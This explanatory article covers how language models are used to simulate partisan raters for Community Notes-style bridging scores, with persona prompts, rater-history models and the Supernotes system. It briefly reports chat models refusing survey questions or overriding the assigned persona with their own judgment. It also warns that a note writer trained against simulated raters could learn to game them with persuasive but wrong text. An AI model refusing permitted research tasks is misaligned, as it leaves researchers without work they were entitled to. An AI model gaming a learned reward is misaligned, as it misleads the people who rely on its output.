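# Using language models to simulate partisan raters in place of human bridging judgments

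## What a bridging judgment is and why people try to simulate it

A bridging judgment is a verdict that a text has the approval of people who usually disagree. The text can be a fact-checking note, a chatbot's answer to a political question, or a statement meant to speak for a divided group. The best-known system that uses these judgments is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate the corrections. It began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar features. Collecting enough ratings takes time and many volunteers, so researchers have started to use language models to predict them. A simulated rater is a model that outputs the rating a particular person or kind of person would probably give.

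One case shows how notes are ordinarily rated and how fragile the result can be. A post on X claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. The same day, a contributor (a user enrolled in the Community Notes programme) proposed a note refuting the claim. Other contributors rated the note, and after about three hours it reached the status "helpful", at which point X shows a note to everybody who sees the post. Then, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*, an account called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had dropped back to "needs more ratings". This sequence does not prove that the appeal caused the drop, but a note that needs approval from both sides can fail if it loses the approval of just one.

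### How ratings become a score

Nobody tells the system which contributors lean left and which lean right. It infers who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone, using a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published when the programme was still a pilot. A contributor marks a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the usual coding turns into 1, 0.5 and 0. (The 2022 description has only 1 and 0; Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, use all three values in a refit on 212.9 million public ratings.) The model then predicts the rating r that user u gives to note n:

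r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is a baseline for the whole system, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of the individual rater. Some people approve of nearly everything.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of a note's ratings that raters' viewpoints and leniency do not explain. Community Notes uses it as the helpfulness score.
- f_u and f_n are the rater factor and the note factor, the positions of the rater and of the note on an inferred line of disagreement. Their product is positive when rater and note sit on the same side of zero and negative when they sit on opposite sides.

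The line is the one that best accounts for the pattern of who disagrees with whom, and about which notes. This pattern is the polarity structure of the ratings. The formula has no term for politics, but on X the line corresponds to left and right, according to Andreou and Sirivianos. They also find evidence for a second axis that the live system leaves out.

The bridging comes from how the model is fitted. Fitting minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Explaining a good rating by the note's general appeal therefore incurs five times the penalty of explaining it by shared viewpoint, so where both explanations fit, the model attributes most of the rating to viewpoint.

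A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose every rater sits at either +1 or −1 on the line, no rater is unusually lenient, the baseline is 0.5, and each note has ten ratings. The real system estimates all these quantities together, but with them held fixed, the published penalties give the following values.

| Ratings the note receives | Plain average | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
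| Five "helpful" from each side | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Five "helpful" from one side, five "somewhat helpful" from the other | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Five "helpful" from one side, five "not helpful" from the other | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Ten "helpful", all from one side | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

In the 2022 system, a note was labeled "helpful" if its intercept was at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between stayed at "needs more ratings". Of the four notes in the table, only the one with full support from both sides qualifies as "helpful". The note supported by ten like-minded raters has the same perfect average, but its intercept is 0.08 because the factor accounts for nearly all of that support.

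The table also shows that the factors matter when one side has more raters than the other, which is usually the case on X. With equal numbers from each side, the intercept is little more than the plain average minus the baseline, and a careful poll would do about as well as the model. Wojcik and colleagues report that most ratings came from people who saw a note during their normal use of Twitter, so followers of a post's author were much more likely to rate the notes on that post.

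The 2022 version also ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It fitted the model once, dropped note authors with poor records and raters whose early ratings too often contradicted the provisional results, and then fitted it again. Dropping these people removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. The current pipeline combines several such models. As Andreou and Sirivianos describe it, the pipeline also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so that a strongly one-sided note cannot pass on its intercept alone.

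The note intercept is one example of a bridging score, a number computed from many ratings that rises with approval across opposed groups. Those groups can still differ in how much they approve of a high-scoring note. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users about 46 notes that the algorithm had scored fairly high, including some that scored too low to be displayed. Nearly 80% of Democrats called the notes somewhat or extremely helpful for understanding the issue, compared with close to half of Republicans. The partisan gap, which is the difference between the average ratings that two political groups give the same text, was about thirty percentage points. Both groups had nonetheless rated the algorithm's selections higher than those of simpler methods in a survey four months earlier, by about three points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans.

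It is unclear which groups simulated raters should represent. Telling a model to answer as a Republican produces an estimate of how Republicans would respond. But Community Notes scores depend on positions that the algorithm infers from people's past ratings of notes, and these positions need not closely match party membership.

### Too few ratings, too late

Most posts with a proposed note never show one. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes on 233,908 posts from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes, or 10.0%. Even if each displayed note was on a different post, fewer than 19% of the posts ever showed one. Of the displayed notes, 30.2% later disappeared, as the Kennedy note did.

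The share of notes that reach "helpful" barely changed over the next two years. Andreou and Sirivianos found a rate of 10.85% in a June 2026 snapshot. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9.0% of human-written notes and 14.1% of AI-written ones from February to early May 2026 reached "helpful". The median human-written note had 23 raters and the median AI-written note had 12. Collaborative notes, which a language model drafts and contributors help to revise, had a median of five raters, and only 1.8% of them reached "helpful". These notes are mostly on posts that attract no other note, so the small number of raters may not fully explain their low rate.

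Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by the team that runs the programme, report that 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, in practice the minimum for display. But only 10.4% of human-written notes that do collect ten ratings, or reach a verdict sooner, become "helpful", so most notes would fail even with plenty of raters. Faster ratings would help some good notes get displayed, and would probably help at least as much by identifying the notes that will fail before volunteers spend time on them.

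Delay is the clearer loss. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of its note, while the average half-life of reposting is 6.25 hours. If reposting declined steadily at that rate, close to seven-eighths of it would happen before the note appeared.

Programs that write notes do not relieve this shortage of raters, because people still have to read the notes. Arora and colleagues point out that these programs shift the main bottleneck from writing notes to evaluating them. AI already writes a large share of proposed notes, and one program run by the Community Notes team wrote 41% of them in June 2026.

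### Four jobs for a simulated rater

Proposals to use simulated raters differ in how much they leave for people to decide afterwards.

The most modest use of simulated raters is to choose among drafts. A language model writes several versions of a note, simulated raters score each one, and the highest-scoring version goes to human raters. Supernotes, a research system that merges several proposed notes into one, works this way. If the simulated raters choose poorly, human raters never see a better draft, but they can still reject the one they get.

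Pre-screening, or filtering drafts before people rate them, goes further because the simulated ratings determine which texts human raters see. If the filter passes a bad note, contributors waste some ratings and reject it. But if it blocks a good note, no human ratings exist to reveal the error. A filter that systematically underrated notes with one political leaning could therefore look perfectly accurate on the notes it let through.

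A third use is to supply a training reward, the number that a model learns to increase. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose this under the name Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. One model would predict how various types of users would rate a draft, and the system would combine those predictions into an expected note intercept. The note-writing model would then learn to produce drafts with a higher intercept. They report no results, but they warn that the writer could settle into a safe, bland style or learn to sound persuasive and neutral while getting facts wrong. Training also makes any flaw in the simulated raters more harmful, because a writer trained against them for long enough would tend to learn to produce whatever they overrate. Checking the finished text with the same raters would not expose the problem. Grading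 is also circular when a model's consensus text is judged by the same model or by one that shares its errors.

Finally, simulated raters could replace human ones, and their scores would determine what the public sees. Li and colleagues argue that only humans should rate Community Notes, because people trust a note because a varied community evaluated it, whoever or whatever wrote it. X has kept to that rule. Miller and colleagues describe a system in which AI programs write, filter and delete notes, but contributors' ratings still determine which ones appear. The argument for human raters is about legitimacy, so better predictions alone would not answer it. A reader might accept a correction because people from the other side endorsed it, and a model's forecast that they would endorse it is a different reason to accept it.

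An automated judge can learn to predict directly whether a note will succeed, without simulating anyone's opinion. Simulating the raters separately takes more work, but it shows which side objected, and an editor or a training procedure can use that information.

### Beyond notes, and how to build a rater

The method can be used beyond fact-checking because it needs only a text, people who tend to disagree, and a question they can answer on a scale. Polis, an online public consultation tool that Wojcik and colleagues discuss, groups participants by opinion and promotes statements that find agreement across the groups. Raters from the left and right could similarly judge whether a chatbot's answer about gun control treats the subject fairly. In each case, a developer can replace the people with a set of simulated raters, called a simulated jury, and combine their predicted ratings into one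 score.

There are two main ways to build simulated raters. Persona prompting means instructing a general language model to answer as a described person, such as a conservative voter from Ohio. A rater-history model is a predictor trained on real people's past ratings, from which it learns each rater's habits. The second method requires an archive of ratings like the one Community Notes publishes, whereas a persona can rate a kind of text that nobody has rated before.

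Either method depends on how closely the simulated ratings match those of the people they stand for. Being right on average across many notes is not enough. For example, one note in the table has an intercept of zero because one side found it helpful and the other did not. If the five simulated opponents are too agreeable and answer "helpful", the intercept rises to 0.49, and the note qualifies for display even though real readers are evenly divided on it.

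## Prompting a language model to rate as a partisan

A persona prompt combines a description of a person, the text to be rated and a rating scale. The same model can simulate both left-leaning and right-leaning raters, because only the description changes.

### From description to rating

The example prompt below uses an invented post and note. Its first sentence comes from *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026), which used it to produce a liberal persona.

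> Respond as an American liberal Democrat. A social media user posted: "Crime in our city has doubled under this mayor." Another user proposes adding this note: "Police figures show that reported crime rose by 4% during the mayor's term." How helpful is the note as context for the post? Answer with one letter. A: helpful. B: somewhat helpful. C: not helpful.

For the right-leaning rater, only the first sentence changes:

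> Respond as an American conservative Republican. A social media user posted: "Crime in our city has doubled under this mayor." [The rest is identical.]

The question and scale should match what the human raters saw, and studies of human raters differ on both. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gave people two options, helpful or not helpful. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) used a scale from 0 to 10 and reminded raters that a note should put the post in context. The three options above are the ones Community Notes uses.

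The simplest way to read the answer is to run the prompt many times and average the replies. The alternative is to use the probabilities behind a single reply. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible token. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) added up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "Trump" and "TRUMP", then rescaled the totals to sum to 1. Suppose the crime prompt gives 0.40 to the variants of A, 0.24 to B, 0.16 to C and 0.20 to irrelevant words. After rescaling, the three options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If A ("helpful") is worth 1, B ("somewhat helpful") 0.5 and C 0, the expected rating is 0.65. Taking only the most likely answer would give 1, even though half the rescaled probability is on lower ratings.

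A model can also reply in its own words, and a program can then place the reply on the scale by its similarity to reference sentences. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test of this technique on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The technique reproduced people's ranking of the products with about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. Party loyalty probably has little effect on how people choose these products, so the figure may not hold for political notes.

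### The first silicon samples

Most work of this kind goes back to a 2023 paper in *Political Analysis* by Argyle and colleagues. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to create one simulated respondent for each real participant in several American surveys, and called the result a silicon sample. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so they wrote each profile in the first person and left the last sentence unfinished.

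In one experiment, researchers used 2,107 first-person profiles to prompt GPT-3 for lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. A typical profile began "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." The researchers then showed human and GPT-3 lists to 2,873 people, who thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists. They also guessed the writer's party correctly for about 60% of the human lists and 53% of the GPT-3 lists, compared with 33% expected by chance.

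The second experiment gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each person, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, and had it complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". GPT-3 gave a Trump vote an average probability of 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the real respondents. For the 2020 election, which came after GPT-3's training data ended, the figures were 0.472 for GPT-3 and 0.412 for the respondents. Across the three elections from 2012 to 2020, the simulated vote matched the real person's vote in 85% to 89% of cases. The match was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for pure independents, where choosing between the two candidates at random would match about 50% of the time.

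Predicting votes is an easy test of a simulated partisan, because a strong Republican's party nearly determines their vote. Partisans' ratings of notes are probably harder to predict, because party doesn't determine whether someone finds a note about crime figures helpful.

In the third experiment, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's answers to the 2016 election survey, laid out as an interview, and produced the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues compared how strongly pairs of answers were associated in the human and simulated data, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average difference was −0.026. They did not check whether GPT-3 predicted each individual's twelfth answer, and said they did not expect exact matches.

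### Labels, profiles and life stories

Later researchers varied how much information about the person they gave the model. The simplest option is a party label alone, and a single label can have a large effect. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that, in simulations of a European survey, adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A demographic profile adds details such as age, income and race. A life story places these facts within a biography.

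The prompt can use a person's own answers or posts instead of the invented biography, as in the eleven-answer experiment. This requires data from a real person. If the data are past ratings of notes, the prompt contains much the same information that a rater-history model uses.

A model asked to answer as a Republican might answer as Republicans do, or as outsiders imagine they do. If it does the latter, a simulated jury meant to represent both parties may contain only one party's views and its picture of the other's. In 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested life stories on this problem. Ordinary opinion questions can't easily separate the two cases, because people on both sides know the typical party positions, so the team chose questions on which partisans are known to misjudge each other.

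To create the personas, language models answered ten open-ended interview questions about each persona's life, neighborhood, political views, health and similar subjects. Each answer took the earlier ones into account, and the finished backstories averaged about 2,100 words. A separate model, Gemini 2.0, screened out contradictions, stray code and other faults. The team then gave each persona a demographic questionnaire and paired every real survey respondent with a persona of similar age, gender, education, income, race and party.

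The human data came from three American surveys:

- In 2022, 1,886 Democrats and 1,551 Republicans judged whether members of each party were more or less moral, hard-working, open-minded, intelligent and honest than other Americans. The hostility gap is the difference between in-party and out-party ratings.
- In 2021, 1,536 partisans answered whether they would support six ways of undermining democracy, such as ignoring court rulings by the other party's judges, and whether most people in the other party would. The subversion gap compares the willingness that people attributed to opponents with the willingness that people reported themselves.
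- In 2018, 1,053 partisans rated how warmly they felt toward the other party and how warmly they thought the other party felt toward theirs. The perceived-dislike gap is the amount by which they overestimated the other side's coldness.

The table gives each gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Each cell lists the value for Democrats first and Republicans second. The simulated results come from the open model Qwen2-72B, except in the last row.

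| Source of the answers | Hostility gap | Subversion gap | Perceived-dislike gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 2.21 / 2.26 | 1.89 / 1.95 | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| Profile as questions and answers | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.34 / 1.21 | 1.68 / 2.80 |
| Profile in the first person ("I am") | 0.43 / 0.57 | 1.60 / 1.47 | 0.32 / 2.25 |
| Profile in the second person ("You are") | 0.67 / 0.63 | 1.28 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 2.09 |
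| Earlier life-story method | 0.88 / 1.23 | 1.26 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 1.38 |
| Interview life story | 1.00 / 1.56 | 1.72 / 1.58 | 0.52 / 1.57 |
| GPT-4o with life story and expert notes | 3.63 / 3.76 | 3.60 / 4.56 | −0.26 / 0.68 |

With Qwen2-72B, the interview stories came closest to the real respondents in five of the six comparisons with other personas. They still produced less than half of the Democrats' hostility effect and about twice the Republicans' perceived-dislike effect. In separate tests with Mistral-Small, longer stories and a larger pool of stories both brought the answers closer to the human ones. Screening for consistency had a larger effect, cutting the distance between simulated and human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

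The GPT-4o row shows a different error. The model received the life story and observations written from a political scientist's viewpoint, and reasoned through the options before answering. For Democrats, its raw hostility gap was 1.26, smaller than the human gap of 1.63, but its Cohen's d was much larger because the simulated people's answers varied too little. Dividing each gap by its d gives a typical spread of 0.35 among the simulated people and 0.74 among real respondents. GPT-4o also got the direction of the Democrats' perceived-dislike gap wrong.

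These results favor life stories over short profiles, though life stories require far longer prompts. But the surveys measured opinions about parties, and none of the personas rated a note or any other text. A biography that helps a model express dislike of Democrats may be less helpful when the model has to judge whether a note cites a good source.

### What a party label changes inside the model

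Kozlowski and colleagues examined how the bare labels affect a model's internal word associations. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, which acts as a position in space. The researchers defined 33 lines through this space, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative, using ten pairs of opposite words for each. They measured where 9,493 common words fell on these lines under the liberal persona, the conservative persona, an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and no instruction.

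Without an instruction, a word's place on the liberal–conservative line in Llama 3.1 8B, the study's main model, was almost unrelated to its place on the good–bad line (a correlation of 0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" with the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), while words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" with the conservative persona (0.79). The next largest changes were on the collective–individual, soft–hard and feminine–masculine lines. For example, "hard" moved closer to "good" and "strong" under the conservative persona.

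The eight models in the study changed in similar ways. To see whether the changes resembled real political language, Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens per side. The differences between the two personas had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the liberal and conservative texts. The new associations also affected how Llama rated words. When the researchers pushed its internal state along one line, its ratings on other lines shifted too, and the active persona's associations predicted those shifts better than the opposite persona's did.

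So a one-sentence label adds partisan vocabulary to a model's answer and also alters the signals that developers use to monitor its internal state. But the study doesn't compare the model with human raters, and its partisan texts come largely from journalists, podcasters and campaigns. People who write for a party's audience are likely to be more consistent partisans than their readers. A persona that resembles this material could therefore be a poor imitation of an ordinary Republican reading a note about crime, even if it imitates a campaign email well.

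### Where the method breaks

The results can depend heavily on wording. The two short biographies in the table above contain similar facts and differ mainly in whether they begin "I am" or "You are", but the Republican subversion effect falls from 1.47 to 0.35. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four other choices that could change a silicon sample: the model, the amount of demographic detail, the handling of the answer scale, and the temperature (which controls how often the model selects less likely tokens) or reasoning effort. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports the one that best matches a human survey may have found a prompt that works only for that survey.

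A model's habits as an assistant can also override the persona. The Berkeley team used models without chat training for its life stories because chat models caused several problems. They tended to invent young professionals in technology jobs, whatever person the team had requested. DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer a survey question about closing voting stations in areas that support the other party. Another chat model answered "Never" on the grounds that it should stand by what was fair, instead of answering as the person it was meant to represent. Kozlowski and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in Llama 3.1 8B, which tended to endorse liberal positions by default and seldom denied climate change even as a conservative. Whether these habits make simulated raters less accurate for one side than the other is a separate question.

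A calm, neutral note with a source is close to what developers train an assistant to write. If that training affects the model's ratings, the liberal and conservative personas may both approve such a note, so simulated opponents could approve notes too readily.

Even when a model adopts a partisan persona, it may answer as a typical member of the group and miss the range of opinion within it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer 100 opinion questions as 100 people with varied demographic profiles. When they repeated a sample of these prompts 50 times each, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question. Although a real Republican would also mostly repeat the same answer, a short profile fits thousands of Republicans who disagree with one another,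 and the model gives all of them one opinion. On average, 46% of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the real survey results.

Reading token probabilities does not necessarily recover the missing variety. In simpler tests, where Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly how often to choose each option, the most likely answer was sometimes more than a million times as probable as the next. Training models to follow instructions seems to be part of the cause. In OLMo-2, a model family with a fully public training process, the error grew at every stage of this training, from 0.236 to 0.442 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The 2020 GPT-3 had no such training, so the early results of Argyle and colleagues may not carry over to a modern chat model given the same profiles.

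When Jang and colleagues dropped the personas and asked GPT-4o in a single question what share of the public would choose each option, the mismatch fell from 46% to 22%. The equivalent for a note would be to ask what share of Republicans would find it helpful, though their test covered the public as a whole and not each party. When each simulated person must answer separately, they recommend varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question, which reduced the error by 21%. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from a newer model, GPT-5.4, still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

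The loss of variety matters most for notes that divide a party. Suppose 60% of Republicans would call the crime note helpful and 40% would not. A model that always gives the more common answer would produce 100% Republican approval, and adding a hundred more simulated raters with the same prompt would not change the result. If real approval fell to 40%, the simulated figure would drop from 100% to zero.

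## Training a predictor on raters' past ratings

A rater-history model learns from triples of a text, a rater and the rating that person gave. For each triple, the model outputs a probability for every possible rating, and training adjusts the model to make the actual rating more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the actual rating's probability. If a contributor rated a note "helpful", the penalty is 0.11 when the model gave that rating a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 when it gave a probability of 0.2.

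The Community Notes formula also learns from past ratings, but it cannot predict anything about a note that nobody has rated, because it estimates the note intercept and note factor from that note's own ratings. A rater-history model uses the note's wording instead. A language model converts the wording into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The rater-history model can then use ratings of similar old notes to make predictions about a new one.

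The rater also has to enter the model in some form, and the choice determines whom the model can simulate:

- With an identifier, each rater has a separate list of numbers, which starts out random and changes during training until it reflects that person's habits. This works only for people in the training data.
- With a learned position, the rater is a point on a line of disagreement, such as the rater factor in Community Notes. Anyone who has rated enough notes has a position, so the model can simulate them without new training.
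- With past answers, the model reads something the person has written or a list of their earlier responses. A newcomer has to supply only that text.

### Three projects from 2022

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, modeled groups rather than individuals and used tweets instead of ratings. They continued training two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one on tweets by Democratic supporters and the other on tweets by Republican supporters, with about 4.8 million tweets for each. They inferred each user's party from the politicians that user followed. To compare the parties' views of Joe Biden, for example, they had each copy complete "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times and averaged the sentiment of the results.

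The test was to identify which party felt warmer toward each of 30 people and groups in an April 2020 survey. The trained copies were right about 29 times out of 30. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model given a persona prompt ("As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think"), was right 28 times with its best wording and 25 times with each of three others. But searching the tweets for each name and averaging the sentiment of the matches also gave 28 correct answers. The trained copies may have worked in much the same way, since 65% to 70% of the tweets they generated with the best wording were already in their training data.

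In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) modeled individual raters rather than groups. Their data came from 17,280 people who rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. The raters also reported their politics, race, gender, age and other characteristics. The model combined embeddings of the comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater. It was tested on new comments, rated by people whose other ratings were in its training data.

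A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding individual identifiers reduced it to 0.61. Group labels therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, even though they covered much more than party. This is a bad sign for simulated raters built from a party label and a few demographic facts. But some of the gain from identifiers may not matter for bridging, because they capture how readily each person calls anything toxic as well as the person's opinions. Community Notes already removes the equivalent tendency, leniency, from its scores.

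Gordon and colleagues also introduced the idea of choosing a simulated jury's composition, for example six conservatives and six liberals. Their system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. They tested such averages on 550 comments that ten real people had rated. The average prediction for those ten people missed their real average by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Averaging helps because errors about individual jurors partly cancel out, but it does not remove errors that shift most of the jurors' predicted ratings in the same direction.

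Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, predicted people's preferences without needing their earlier ratings. Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom each wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, turned the opinions into draft consensus statements, which the participants rated on a seven-point scale. Six ratings from one person give up to 15 pairs in which that person preferred one draft to the other. A second model was trained on these pairs to predict the preferred draft from the question, the drafts and the person's written opinion.

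This second model is a personalized reward model, which predicts how much a particular person would agree with a statement. The finished system wrote 16 statements and selected the one with the highest average predicted agreement. The researchers recruited new participants for every session, so the reward model always had to predict the agreement of people who were not in its training data.

The reward model helped only a little. In a regression on participants' agreement, selecting among 16 statements had an effect of 0.12 over taking a single statement from the same writing model, while training the writing model on highly rated statements had an effect of 0.40 over prompting it with examples. In a separate evaluation, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between choosing the statement with the best average and choosing the one that the least satisfied member would like most.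 The participants may not have disagreed enough for the choice of rule to matter, since on about half the questions everyone in the group started on the same side.

### Reinforcement learning on one person's politics

More recent work trains a language model to answer as one person or party. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, did this for 18 candidates in the 2023 Swiss elections, six German parties and 21 respondents to an American election survey. Each American model trained on 67 of its respondent's answers and then predicted 12 others.

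Training has two stages. The model first learns the required format from example arguments, each followed by an answer. During reinforcement learning, it then writes several arguments and answers for the same question. Each attempt earns 1 point if its answer matches the person's actual answer and up to 1 point for format, and loses 0.01 points for every token above or below a target length. Training compares each attempt's score with the average for its batch and makes the better attempts more likely. The prompt includes the country but no information about the person, so anything the model has learned about them is in its weights.

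Berdoz and colleagues compared this with giving an untrained model the person's past answers in the prompt. The table shows macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100. Each possible answer gets a score that combines how often the model is right when it predicts that answer with how often it predicts that answer when the person gave it. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores. The Swiss questions allowed only yes or no, while the others also allowed a neutral answer.

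| Model and method | Swiss candidates | German parties | American respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, past answers in the prompt | 56.0 | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both training stages | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| Magistral 24B, past answers in the prompt | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
| Magistral 24B, both training stages | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

Training beat prompting in every comparison, but the large margins were on the datasets where prompting did worse than random answers. Always repeating a person's most common answer would score 27.4 on the German data and 23.0 on the American data. The prompted models scored close to this, so they may have been giving nearly the same answer to every question. On the Swiss questions, where the larger model could make some use of the prompt, training added only 4.5 points. The reinforcement learning stage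 did not always help. Llama's score on the American respondents fell from 42.8 after the first stage to 40.7 after both.

The trained models were generally less accurate for people on the right. To test whether bias in the original Llama model caused this, the researchers reversed every Swiss answer, which turned right-wing profiles into left-wing ones, and trained again. Predictions for the right-wing candidates improved, but were still less accurate than those for the original left-wing candidates. Bias in the model could therefore explain part of the difference, though 18 candidates is a small sample.

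On a map of Swiss politics, the models of left-wing candidates were on average to the right of the real candidates, and the models of right-wing candidates were to the left. Simulated raters that shifted toward the center in the same way would agree too often and inflate bridging scores.

Participants in the study answered survey questions, and none of them rated a note. Training a separate model for each person would also be far too expensive for a jury of hundreds. Berdoz and colleagues suggest a single model that takes a compact description of each person as an additional input.

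### Supernotes: two numbers per rater

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Community Notes that already worked roughly this way. The system represents each rater with just two numbers and predicts the ratings on which bridging scores depend.

The system starts with a post whose proposed notes have no verdict yet. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the post and different selections of the notes and writes 100 drafts that merge them. Filters remove drafts that contain new or broken links, exceed 280 characters or use argumentative or speculative language. A simulated jury scores the remaining drafts, and the one with the highest predicted note intercept becomes the Supernote.

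A neural network predicts one juror's rating of one draft from 1,026 numbers. The post and the draft are each represented by an embedding of 512 numbers. The other two numbers come from the Community Notes algorithm. They are the juror's leniency and their rater factor, which is their position on the line of disagreement. The network isn't given the juror's party, age or name, so only the rater factor represents their politics. The network outputs a probability for each of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful".

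De and colleagues used 2.1 million public ratings of English-language notes, leaving out the pilot years before 2023. They sorted the ratings by date, trained the network on the first 80%, tuned it on the next 10% and tested it on the last 10%. If a note had ratings in more than one period, they removed it from the later ones, so the test contained no notes from the training data. They calculated each rater's position from ratings up to the end of the relevant period. This excludes information from later periods, but a rater's test-period position can apparently reflect some of the ratings the network has to predict. The effect is probably small for people with long rating histories, because one more rating barely changes their two numbers.

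The network reached an AUC of 0.85 on the test ratings, compared with 0.78 for a random forest and 0.71 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that the network assigns an answer such as "helpful" a higher probability in a randomly chosen case where the rater gave that answer than in one where the rater did not. Guessing would score 0.50. A high AUC can come from recognizing good notes, recognizing lenient raters, or predicting which raters will disagree about the same note. Only the last is specific to bridging, and the overall figure does not show how much it contributed.

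### From predicted ratings to a chosen note

De and colleagues first used the network to take each juror's most likely rating, but the juries answered "helpful" too often. A jury that unanimously answers "helpful" produces a score of about 0.6, and predictions clustered at that maximum. The average error against the notes' real scores was 0.16. They then drew each rating at random according to the predicted probabilities, so that a juror with a 60% chance of answering "helpful" gives that answer in 60% of draws. This reduced the average error to 0.09. Drawing ratings works only if the probabilities are realistic, and a comparison with observed frequencies showed no systematic over- or underconfidence.

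The next step is to project the ratings onto the Community Notes space by finding the note intercept and note factor that fit them best. These are the only two unknowns, because the jurors' positions and leniency are already known. The calculation subtracts the system's baseline and the juror's leniency from each rating, then uses least squares to fit a straight line to the remainders plotted against the jurors' rater factors. The line's height at zero is the note intercept, and its slope is the note factor. For example, if the remainders average 0.4 among jurors at −1 and 0.2 among jurors at +1, the note intercept is 0.3 and the note factor is −0.1. The draft's intercept is then below the 0.40 needed for display.

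Because this fit is linear, using each juror's expected rating would give the same score on average as drawing ratings at random, without the noise. Either way, an average error of 0.09 is large compared with the differences that decide a note's status. A note with a real score of 0.35 could easily receive a predicted score above 0.40.

The researchers also tested whether the jury could pick the best of the existing notes on a post. They sampled 2,000 notes from the test period and drew juries uniformly from all Community Notes raters. They then measured precision at 1, which is how often the jury's top note was also the top note according to real ratings.

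| Notes on the post | Precision at 1 |
|---|---|
| Two | 0.76 |
| Three | 0.73 |
| More than three | 0.49 |
| All posts | 0.70 |

Random guessing would pick the best note about 36% of the time overall, 50% of the time with two notes, and at most 25% of the time with more than three. The jury does much better than chance in every case, but with more than three notes it misses the best one about half the time. In actual use, it chooses among up to 100 drafts that all summarize the same few notes. These drafts are probably harder to tell apart than notes by different people, although choosing the second-best of several near-identical drafts would do little harm.

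### What people thought of the Supernotes

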